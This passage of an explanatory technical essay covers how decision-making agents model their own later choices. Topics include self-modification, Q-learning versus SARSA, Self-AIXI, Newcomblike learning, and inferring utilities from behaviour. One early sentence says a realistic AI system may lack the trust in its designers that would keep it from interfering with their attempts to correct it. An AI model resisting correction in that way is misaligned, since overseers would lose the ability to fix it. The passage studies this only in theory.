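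To show that such an agent has no reason to modify itself, Demski and colleagues therefore have to rule out coordination failures. They also assume that each modification can fix only one later choice and cannot trigger another modification. The proof compares forcing a later choice with leaving it open.

Under a finer form of the fairness assumption, forcing the choice is worth what the same outward action would be worth if the agent were going to choose that way anyway, which is at most the value of the best later choice. The argument also assumes that the agent has faith in maximisation, meaning it expects a later self that picks the best option to do at least as well as the best option it can identify now. The agent also believes that its later self, choosing alone, will pick the option that best fits its present action, and it knows that its later self will choose by this rule. Leaving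 the choice open is therefore worth at least as much as forcing it.

The agent needs to know how its later self makes decisions, but not which action it will choose. However, the agent must assume that its later self will maximise expected utility, which Demski and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which ordinary probability theory doesn't easily accommodate. Demski and colleagues present their results as mathematical sketches.

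The same definition of trust applies between different agents. An AI system that trusted its designers in this sense would not want to interfere when they tried to correct it. The realistic agent lacks this trust, and the conditions under which an agent trusts itself don't guarantee it, because they rely on both selves having the same utility function and prior beliefs.

Demski and colleagues expect that a better theorem could allow more kinds of modification, though some limits would remain for agents that learn. An agent can try out a reversible change and see how well it works, but it can't do this with a permanent change, because it won't have observed all the consequences at any finite time.

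## Learning the self-model from experience

An agent that can't compute its later choices has to estimate them from experience. Reinforcement learning has two standard rules for this, Q-learning and SARSA, which differ only in their self-models.

Under either rule, the agent keeps a number $Q(s, a)$ for each action in each state, its current estimate of $EU_s[a]$. When it takes $a$ in $s$, it receives a utility $r$ and arrives in $s'$. It then moves $Q(s, a)$ part of the way towards a new estimate:

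$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\,\big]$$

$$\text{SARSA:}\quad Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it, so it has the same self-model as the Bellman optimality equation. SARSA, named for the inputs to its update (state, action, reward, state, action), uses the next action $a'$ that the agent actually takes. Over many visits, each $a'$ occurs as often as the choice function picks it, so SARSA estimates the values of the policy evaluation equation.

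In the problem with Stop and Go, suppose the agent already values Take at 10 and Leave at 0, values Go at 0, and has η = ½. It chooses Go, then chooses Leave by mistake. Q-learning raises its estimate for Go to 5, because it uses the value of Take, the best action available. SARSA keeps the estimate at 0, because it uses the value of Leave, the action the agent chose. If the agent leaves one time in twenty, Q-learning's estimate for Go approaches 10, while SARSA's averages 9.5. With a fixed η, SARSA's estimate never settles, since every mistake lowers it, here by half, so η has to shrink over time.

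### Cliff walking

The best-known comparison of the two rules is the cliff-walking task from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares between these corners are a cliff. In O'Reilly's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control*, each step has a utility of −1, and a step onto the cliff has a utility of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The task has no discount, and the penalty for each step makes one unnecessary.

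While it learns, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random. Each wrong direction therefore has a probability of 1 in 40. Solving the policy evaluation equation for three routes, on the assumption that the agent returns to its route at once after a random step, gives these totals:

| Route | Steps | Total without random actions | Expected total with one action in ten random |
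|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge of the cliff | 13 | −13 | about −52 |
| One row further up | 15 | −15 | about −21 |
| Along the top row | 17 | −17 | about −22 |

On the edge route, the agent falls about once every three trips. Even on the safer routes, it loses nearly 3 to falls, because the starting square is next to the cliff.

Q-learning learns the edge route. When a random step takes the agent over the edge, the estimate for stepping down from that square drops sharply, but the estimates for the squares before it don't change, because a bad action doesn't lower the maximum as long as there is a better one. Q-learning's estimate for the start is therefore −13, although the agent loses about four times as much on each trip.

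Under SARSA, the −100 enters the estimate for a step along the edge, because the next action is sometimes a step down, and it then enters the estimate for the step before that. Each edge square still ahead lowers the value of the route by at least 100/40 = 2.5. Ten such squares lower it by far more than a detour of two or four steps does, so SARSA learns to keep away from the edge.

The tutorial *Temporal Difference Learning* shows SARSA taking the top row. Zhong also found that SARSA chose a longer path away from the cliff, in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*. By exact calculation, the row below the top one is about one point better, but a learner that occasionally loses 100 points can easily miss a difference that small.

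While the random actions continue, SARSA's self-model is true and Q-learning's is false. If the designer later switches the random actions off, the Q-learning agent walks the edge safely and gets −13. The tutorial *Part 4* reduces the share of random actions from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over 2,000 attempts, and Q-learning's results then overtake SARSA's. The edge route is best for the agent's actual behavior only when fewer than about one action in 130 is random. SARSA therefore suits an agent that will keep making mistakes after training, while Q-learning suits an agent that will make them only during training.

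### Forecasting from a mixture of policies

Both rules, in this form, need a table of states. AIXI needs only its history, but it has to search through all possible futures. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replaced the search with a learned forecast. Their agent, Self-AIXI, considers a class of policies that it might be following and gives each policy π a weight ω. Its self-model ζ is the weighted average:

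$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

After each action, the agent multiplies the weight of every policy by $\pi(a \mid h)/\zeta(a \mid h)$, so policies that predicted the action well gain weight. It also keeps a mixture ξ of possible environments, as AIXI does. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility on the assumption that it will follow ζ afterwards:

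$$a = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

Suppose that Self-AIXI faces the problem with Stop and Go repeatedly. It starts with equal weight on two policies, one that always takes at the second choice and one that tosses a coin. It forecasts Take with probability 0.75, so it values Go at 7.5 and chooses it. At the second choice it takes, because taking yields 10 and the alternative yields 0, whatever the self-model forecasts. This raises the weight of the policy that always takes from ½ to ⅔, so in the next round the agent values Go at about 8.3.

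The agent's choice is thus always at least as good as its forecast, and its forecasts then come to match its choices. The agent plans only one step ahead, but as it learns that its choices improve on its forecasts, it comes to expect similar improvements at later steps. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall compared with AIXI tends to 0 over time in every environment in its class, when both agents' prospects are measured by the mixture ξ (Theorem 18). The result also holds for utility in the true environment if, in addition, ξ comes to predict correctly what would happen under AIXI's policy (Theorem 21).

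They also prove that if some policy can learn to be optimal in every environment in the class, Self-AIXI can too (Theorem 22). This requires a self-model that is already almost as good as the policies it is compared with, and they have not yet found an interesting class of policies that meets this requirement. In experiments with computable approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

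### Does the class contain the agent's own policy?

The proofs assume that the class of policies contains the one that Self-AIXI actually follows. Adding that policy to the class may not be enough, because the addition changes the mixture, which changes the agent's choices, and the agent may then no longer follow the policy that the modeller added. Catt and colleagues left this problem open. Game theorists call it the grain of truth problem, because the agent's beliefs have to give the truth at least some weight.

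Reflective oracles, the imaginary devices from the procrastination paradox, offer a solution. Cole Wyeth and others used them for Self-AIXI in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). If the class contains every policy that a program with such an oracle can compute, and one such program computes the agent's own policy, then that policy is in the class. The paper suggests that Self-AIXI arguably describes human planning too, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

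Even when the class contains the right policy, the agent may not learn it. Suppose we change the example so that both policies stop at the first choice, and the agent gives a weight of only 0.1 to the one that would take at the second. It forecasts Take with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, values Go at 5.5, and stops. Since both policies stop there, the weights stay the same. The agent never reaches the second choice, where it would in fact take, so it keeps collecting 6 when it could have 10, even though it perfectly forecasts everything it actually does.

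Catt and colleagues therefore add a condition on actions the agent doesn't take, called being sensible off-policy. The largest expected shortfall after any action must be less than 1/γ times the expected shortfall after the agent's own action. At γ = 0.99, it can be only about 1 per cent larger, and this margin shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. They conjecture that their agent meets the condition except in exotic cases.

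In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) follow Wyeth in calling the assumptions of this proof unjustified. They remove the off-policy condition by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability τ. In the example, the agent then sometimes chooses Go at random, sees itself take afterwards, and corrects its forecast. With τ = 0.1, it learns that it takes 95 per cent of the time, so Go is worth 9.5. Because the random actions never stop, Self-AIXI only comes within some margin of the best policy, and the margin depends on τ. The agent's own policy must still be in the class.

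Kim and Lee also propose an agent, AIQI, that has no model of the environment. It predicts its own future total directly from its history and each possible action, much as SARSA does. They prove that it too eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best policy, but the proof requires demanding settings. Suppose γ is 0.99, utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and totals are rescaled to the same range. To guarantee a margin of 0.1, at most one action in 10,000 may be random, and each prediction must cover 917 steps. As γ approaches 1, the permitted share of random actions falls to 0 and the number of steps grows without bound.

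None of these theorems covers an undiscounted agent. They hold only as time goes to infinity, so the method that extended Everitt and colleagues' theorem to a finite undiscounted life doesn't help. However, the form of Self-AIXI's recursion doesn't depend on the discount. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also replaces the agent's maximum with a softmax, which gives the 2016 definition with a learned forecast in place of the true choice function.

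### Agents that predict their own actions and the world together

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Its actions change only the weights of policies, and its observations change only the weights of environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of belief. Its embedded Bayesian agents consider whole universes, each specifying how the agent will act and how everything else will respond. A single mixture of universes, ρ, predicts both the agent's actions and its observations, and both change the universes' weights.

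An action can then be evidence about the world, particularly about other agents that reason in the same way. Suppose that an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever it does itself, the agent gives probability $c$ to the other player being an exact copy of it, and otherwise expects the other player to toss a coin. Cooperating is then worth

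$$3c + 1.5\,(1 - c) = 1.5 + 1.5c$$

and defecting is worth

$$c + 2.5\,(1 - c) = 2.5 - 1.5c$$

so the agent cooperates if $c$ is above a third. Self-AIXI would defect, because its own action doesn't change its forecast of the other player's, and for any fixed forecast defecting pays 1 more.

In this approach, called evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the action that would be the best news to receive. Meulemans and colleagues adopt it partly because it makes such cooperation possible, and partly because current AI sequence-prediction models also work with conditional probabilities. The rest of their framework depends on this substantial assumption. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, an agent should defect even against an exact copy of itself.

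The simplest embedded agent, like Self-AIXI, picks the action with the highest expected utility, assuming that its self-model ρ correctly predicts everything afterwards, including its own behavior. Another version plans $k$ steps ahead and uses ρ after that. As ρ learns to predict the choices this planning produces, the value at the end of the $k$ steps comes to include another $k$ steps of planning, and so on. Under further assumptions, such an agent converges to one that plans without limit.

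Meulemans and colleagues prove that if ρ gives the true universe some weight, the agent's predictions of its own actions and observations converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities (Theorem 3.11). Here, too, the agent's beliefs have to include the agent, because its policy is part of the true universe. That policy depends on the agent's prior, so a designer who changes the prior also changes the universe that the prior has to include. They solve this problem with reflective oracles and with their own construction, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can reason about programs that use it. They also prove that several such agents playing together converge to a kind of equilibrium in which each responds nearly optimally to its own beliefs about the universe, including how similar the others are to it. As in the other two frameworks, γ is below 1.

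The version that optimises over all possible policies also needs ρ to give every action a positive probability after every history, since a forecast conditional on an action with zero probability is undefined. The agent therefore assigns probabilities to the actions it is deliberating about, which Levi and Spohn thought it couldn't do.

### When the environment responds to the policy

So far, the world has responded only to what a learner does, but other people may also respond to what they expect it to do. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), give the example of self-driving cars. On any one day, driving carefully may be the better choice. But once other drivers know that the cars always do so, they cut the cars off more often, and careful driving loses some of its advantage.

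To study such cases, Bell and colleagues let both the transition probabilities and the utilities depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. Their main example is Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take one closed box or take it together with an open one. A predictor who knows the agent's policy has decided whether to fill the closed box. In their version, if the agent takes one box with probability $p$, the closed box contains 10 with probability $p$ and is otherwise empty, and the open box always contains 5. The policy's expected utility is

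$$10p + 5\,(1 - p) = 5 + 5p$$

so the best policy is always to take one box, which gives 10. But at any fixed $p$, taking both boxes gives 5 more than taking one. A learner that estimates a value for each action discovers this and takes both boxes more and more often. As it does so, the predictor fills the closed box less often, and the agent ends up with 5.

Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it may take is the best one given that policy. They prove that a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided it eventually takes the action with the highest estimated value almost all the time and its estimates would become accurate if its policy converged (Theorem 2). Q-learning and SARSA meet the condition on estimates if they try every action infinitely often, their learning rates shrink suitably, and the environment changes continuously with the policy. Every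 environment with this continuity has at least one ratifiable policy (Theorem 3). These results assume a discount factor below 1, which is normally set to 0 in problems with a single state, such as Newcomb's.

So an agent can have an accurate self-model, respond to it optimally, and still get only half of what it could have had, as the endless payment problem showed in another way. A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose that an agent plays against someone who follows the same policy, and that both get 2 if they choose A, 1 if they choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because a player who switched to A alone would get nothing instead of 1. Choosing A with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, although its expected payoff is only 2/3.

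A learner may also fail to converge. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will choose, and the agent gets 10 if it escapes him. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always takes its top-rated action, apart from increasingly rare random ones, never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so its policy never settles. But Bell and colleagues simulated a softmax learner in a variant where the ratifiable policy chooses one of the cities two times in three, and it converged reliably to that policy if its noise decreased slowly enough.

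Slowly decreasing noise doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mix, but a softmax learner close to that mix tends to move away from it. They proved that its policy almost surely never converges (Theorem 6). They suspect, but have not proved, that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors when a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −10, and the opponent uses the agent's own probabilities. In their simulations of a learner that occasionally acts at random, the agent kept switching between favourite actions, and each phase lasted longer than the one before.

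The share of time that a learner spends on each action may converge even when its policy doesn't. If the shares converge in a single-state problem and the learner almost always takes its top-rated action, then every action whose share doesn't shrink to zero must be worth the same when the learner always plays it (Theorem 7). Both cities in Death in Damascus meet this condition, because a learner that always goes to the same city always dies.

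Kim and Lee's guarantee for AIQI doesn't contradict any of this, because their environments depend only on the history of actions and observations. An embedded agent like those of Meulemans and colleagues might take one box in Newcomb's problem if it treated that choice as evidence that the closed box was full. Bell and colleagues mention a more direct remedy, learning a value for each policy instead of each action. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner would compare 10 for one-boxing with 5 for two-boxing and take one box. But there are far more policies than actions, and Bell and colleagues leave open how practical the method would be.

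## Inferring utilities from behaviour

To infer an agent's utilities from its choices, an observer has to work backwards through the recursion. Suppose an agent facing Stop and Go takes the 6 for stopping, and the observer doesn't know the utility $x$ of Take. If the agent expects to maximise later, it values Go at $x$, so $x$ must be below 6. If it expects to choose at random later, it values Go at $x/2$, so $x$ could be anything up to 12. The observer therefore has to know or guess the agent's self-model to infer its utilities.

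Economists and AI researchers developed methods for this problem separately. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two traditions. Economists mostly want to predict how people will respond to a change, such as a lower tax on cars. AI researchers want machines to learn tasks whose utility functions are hard to write down, such as scrambling an egg. Both groups usually assume that people choose well apart from random variation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wanted to relax this assumption.

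### Inferring utilities, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues describe an agent by five properties:

$$\theta = (p, U, Y, k, \alpha)$$

Here $p$ is the agent's beliefs about the world, $U$ its utilities, $k$ its discount strength and α its noise parameter. The type $Y$ specifies whether the agent is undiscounted, naive or sophisticated. The agent's beliefs are probabilities for the possible states, which it updates by Bayes's rule after each observation. It values an action by averaging over the states it considers possible, and its self-model has to forecast its later beliefs as well as its later actions.

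After seeing the actions $a_0, \dots, a_T$, the observer gives each possible agent the probability

$$P(\theta \mid a_0, \dots, a_T) \;\propto\; P(\theta) \prod_{t=0}^{T} C_\theta(a_t; s_t)$$

The first factor is the observer's prior probability for this agent. The second is the probability that such an agent would take these actions, which comes from its choice function. (If the agent is unsure of the state, its current beliefs replace $s_t$.) Evans and colleagues use a uniform prior over each property within fixed limits, divide the continuous properties into a grid, and calculate the result for every combination.

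An agent's behaviour can fit several combinations of utilities and beliefs. Suppose that an agent takes the long way to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. It may have been avoiding donuts. Or it may have wanted noodles and settled for the café when it found the shop closed. The second explanation requires both a high utility for noodles and a belief that the shop was open. If the agent thought the shop was closed, the observer learns nothing about how much it likes noodles.

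### How the assumed self-model changes the conclusion

The earlier problem, in which the shorter of two routes to a café passes a donut shop, shows how much the inferred utilities depend on the agent's type. Suppose the observer knows that the café meal is worth 10, or 9.9 by the long route, but not what the donut is worth. Assume also that agents maximise without noise and that those that discount have $k = 1$. Each path then implies the following about the donut's utility.

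| Observed path | Undiscounted | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, then donut | above 10 | above 5 | above 5.94 | above 7.5 |
| Short route, then café | below 10 | below 5 | below 5 | below 7.5 |
| Long route to the café | never happens | never happens | 5 to 5.94 | never happens |

The naive agent in that problem valued the donut at 5.5 and ate it. An observer who assumes that the agent doesn't discount concludes that it prefers the donut to the café. An observer who assumes that the agent is sophisticated makes a smaller error but still rules out the true value. An observer can tell the agent's type only if the agent takes the long route.

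An agent may also do nothing because of its self-model. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a utility of −1, exercising at the next step has a utility of −16, and the benefits at the step after that have a utility of 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, but once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it does not join. An observer who assumes no discounting would infer that the benefits are worth less than 17.

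An observer can also explain odd behaviour as noise. In one path that Evans and colleagues studied, the agent walks towards the café but stops at a donut shop, although an identical shop was closer to the start. Under their model, this path implies that the agent is either very noisy or naive. If it is naive, it must value the café more than the donut, or it would have gone to the nearer shop. But it can't value the café so much more that it could resist the donut on the way. For example, if the two shops are two and three steps away, the café is four steps away and $k = 1$, the café must be worth between 1.67 and 2 times as much as the donut.

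### Two donuts and one café meal

Evans and colleagues also gave their model three trips by the same agent. The agent eats a donut on two of them and takes the long route to the café on the other. The model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the agent prefers the café. A model that assumes no time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers the donut. It can explain the café trip only as noise, which also makes its predictions about later trips vague.

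A simplified version shows how an observer can infer that an agent prefers the option it chose less often. Suppose the agent makes three trips. The long route is closed on two of them, and the agent eats the donut both times. The route is open on the third, and the agent takes it. Consider a sophisticated agent with $k = 1$ and α = 5 that values the donut at 5.5 and the café at 10. It eats the donut with probability 0.924 when it has to pass the shop, and takes the long route with probability 0.618 when it can. The probability of all three trips is 0.924 × 0.924 × 0.618, or 0.53. An undiscounted agent with the same α fits the trips best if the donut is worth about 0.15 more than the café meal, but even then their probability is only 0.12. An observer who initially considered these two agents equally likely would now give the one that prefers the café a probability of 0.81.

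The full procedure averages over all the utilities instead of picking the best-fitting ones, and as the table shows, a sophisticated agent takes the long route only for a narrow range of donut utilities. This probably helps to explain why Evans and colleagues got only 0.59. The figure also depends on the prior, and it rises if the observer initially considers high noise less likely.

### Comparison with human judges

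Nobody knows the true preferences of an imaginary diner, so Evans and colleagues compared their model with people's judgments. In the first experiment, 120 people saw one or both of the café paths, one typical of a naive agent and the other of a sophisticated agent. They knew that the agent had accurate beliefs, and two earlier trips had suggested that it preferred the café. They then rated four explanations of each path from 1 to 3. The explanations came from a pilot study in which people wrote their own. On average, people rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive path and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. Both were rated higher than explanations such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks.

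The second experiment withheld the agent's earlier trips, and the judges didn't know whether its beliefs were accurate. Thirty-one people explained the naive path and 40 the sophisticated one in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other. People mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked these explanations higher. Evans and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of utilities that temptation requires. They report that people and model agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations, but this is a weak test with only four categories, one of which is "other".

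In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and said which restaurant the agent preferred. Fifty-four per cent chose the café, and the model gave the café a probability of 59 per cent. These figures are close but measure different things, since if every judge had been 59 per cent confident in the café, all of them would have chosen it. The paper gives a margin of 7 points at 95 per cent confidence, but the usual margin for 50 answers to a two-way question is about 14. With either margin, the result is consistent with an even split. It still shows that many people don't simply count meals, because if they did, nearly all of them would have chosen the donut shop.

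Evans and colleagues name two priorities for later work: using more realistic problems and checking the model's inferences against a standard other than human judgment. The second matters because people and the model could make the same mistake.

### What unlimited data leave open

Suppose now that the observer knows the agent's self-model, discounting and noise exactly, and has watched it choose in every state so often that the choice probabilities are certain. The odds between two actions still give only the difference between their expected utilities. An observer can therefore pick any number $h(s)$ for each state, with 0 for terminal states, and change the undiscounted agent's utilities to

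$$U'(s, a) = U(s, a) + \sum_{s'} T(s'; s, a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

without changing its behavior. Every action in $s$ loses the same amount, $h(s)$, from its expected utility. This is called potential-based shaping, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the corresponding result for discounted problems, that behavior alone determines utilities only up to such a change.

For example, let $h$ be 7 at the second choice in the problem with Stop and Go, and 0 elsewhere. Go's utility rises from 0 to 7, Take's falls from 10 to 3 and Leave's falls from 0 to −7. The utilities of Go and Take still add up to 10, and those of Go and Leave to 0, so the agent behaves as before. But if someone removes the second choice, so that Go ends the problem, the agent prefers Stop, because 6 is more than 0, while an observer using the altered utilities predicts Go, because 7 is more than 6.

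Rawat and Rust list several assumptions that let an observer determine utilities from behaviour. The observer may know the utility of one "anchor" action in every state. In the example, knowing that Stop is worth 6 and Leave is worth 0 forces $h$ to be 0 everywhere. The observer may instead assume that utility follows a formula with only a few unknown numbers. Watching the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities also determines the utilities, up to a constant. If the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs either, the usual assumption is that they match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations.

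A wrong anchor is dangerous because an observer cannot detect it from the data. An observer who wrongly believed that Leave was worth −7 would fit the behavior perfectly. Some predictions would still be correct. If Stop rose from 6 to 8, the true and mistaken utilities would give the same forecast, because the change would affect both in the same way. Observers can therefore do useful work without fully identifying utilities. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and whose recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

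The observer also has to decide whether the noise in softmax choice consists of errors or reflects hidden preferences. In the economists' model, the agent makes no errors, but its utility for each action varies from moment to moment for reasons that it knows and the observer doesn't. Under a standard assumption about these variations, its choices follow the softmax formula. The value of a later choice is then the log-sum-exp instead of the average, because the agent will be able to pick whatever suits it at the time. At α = 0.1, an agent that chooses Stop and Go equally often must value Stop at 7.31 if the noise consists of errors, but at 13.13 if it reflects hidden preferences.

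### Unknown discounting

Anchors are not enough to identify an agent's utilities when the observer doesn't know how the agent discounts. Suppose that Go and Leave are worth 0 and that, at α = 1, the agent chooses Go 98 per cent of the time and then almost always takes. An undiscounted agent behaves this way if Stop is worth 6 and Take is worth 10. A sophisticated agent that gives every later step half weight behaves the same way if Take is still worth 10 but Stop is worth only 1, because the expected utility of Go exceeds that of Stop by about 4 in both cases (10 − 6 and 10/2 − 1).

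In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025, text from 2020), Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov proved this generally for sophisticated agents with a last step. Their agents have a standard discount factor δ and a present bias β. Once the observer has fixed an anchor, exactly one set of utilities fits each combination of δ, β and choice probabilities (Theorem 1). Choices alone therefore can't show whether such an agent is biased towards the present.

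Their remedy is to compare situations that have the same immediate utility but different prospects. Suppose Stop and Go each bring the same immediate utility on two days, but the second choice, which follows Go, is worth 10 on one day and 20 on the other. Go's advantage is then 10 higher on the other day for an undiscounted agent, but only 5 higher for one that halves later utility. Two such comparisons usually narrow β and δ to a finite number of pairs, each with its own utilities. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) uses a different approach to reach a single answer for a sophisticated agent.

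In practice, Abbring and colleagues found that data identify the product βδ well but identify β and δ separately only poorly. They recommend looking for behavior that reflects present bias more directly, such as paying to restrict one's own later choices. The sophisticated agent in the café problem would pay to have the donut shop closed, while an undiscounted agent would not. But a naive agent wouldn't pay either, and Abbring and colleagues' method doesn't readily extend to naive agents.

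An observer who knows how an agent discounts may still be unable to tell what it should do without discounting. Skalse and Abate proved that the behavior of a noisy naive or sophisticated agent determines its utilities only up to a version of shaping suited to its type (Theorems 6 and 7). The permitted changes cancel out under the agent's own discounting but not under another. For example, an agent with $k = 1$ values Go at 10/2 = 5 and prefers Stop. Subtracting 10 from both Take and Leave and adding 5 to Go changes none of its choice probabilities, because Go is still worth 5 + 0/2 = 5 to this agent and Take is still 10 better than Leave. Without discounting, however, the change lowers the value of going and then taking from 10 to 5, so the agent ought to go under the original utilities but stop under the new ones.

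This happens in almost every environment with a last step, whenever the two ways of discounting give the next step different weights relative to the present (Theorem 9). The theorem also covers resolute agents and comparisons with an agent that doesn't discount at all. This is a problem for anyone trying to learn a smoker's long-term interests from the smoking alone. But the theorem concerns behavior in a single environment with no other information. An anchor would help here, because knowing that Leave is worth 0 rules out the altered utilities. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which utilities fit a resolute agent, and how badly an observer does when assuming the wrong discounting.

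### When the agent's errors could take any form

All these results assume that the agent belongs to one of a few known types. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. They call the process that turns utilities into behavior a planner, so the agent's self-model is part of its planner. For any behavior and any utilities, some planner produces that behavior from those utilities (Theorem 1), because a planner may ignore the utilities altogether. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, since such a planner can fit its behavior in all of them.

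The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the utilities. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce the behavior, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

- The agent values nothing and acts as it does regardless.
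- It values exactly the actions it takes, and maximises its immediate utility.
- It gives those same actions negative utility, and minimises its immediate utility.

We also can't use simplicity to tell a set of utilities from its opposite. If a planner and a set of utilities fit the behavior, so do the opposite utilities with a planner that reverses them first, and the reversal adds only a few symbols to the description. The man who takes the long route to avoid donuts could be someone who hates the café and consistently acts against his own interests.

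The argument depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. They also considered counting a program's running time, and requiring the planner and the utilities to be about equally complex, but found that neither solves the problem. The mirror-image problem doesn't depend on their less certain claim, that a sensible account of a person's values must be more complex than the absurd ones. They offer this claim as a conjecture, and argue for it from the number of human biases and from disagreement about what counts as rational.

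They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which utilities are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and that no observation of behaviour can supply them. Evans and colleagues build such assumptions into their procedure. It considers only agents that are more likely to take an action the more they value it, and that depart from the best choice only through noise, false beliefs or hyperbolic discounting, which excludes the mirror images. The human judges presumably made similar assumptions when they attributed a detour to temptation. Their agreement with the model is therefore better evidence that people share these assumptions than that the assumptions are true.

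Looking inside the agent may help reveal its utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a confident opponent. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If her program estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money. If it estimates them from his manner and calls when they are poor, she wants to lose. But an observer can tell these programs apart only by knowing what their variables stand for, which is much harder to establish for a human brain than for a program with labelled variables.

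A more recent method, described in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), takes the missing information from examples. It trains on behavior whose utilities are already known, then predicts the utilities behind new behavior, however flawed. The researcher doesn't have to specify what kinds of errors people make. But the predictions are reliable only if the new agents make the same kinds of errors as those in the examples, and someone has to supply the utilities for the examples. If the examples include people who smoke every day, whoever supplies the utilities must first decide whether those people want to smoke.
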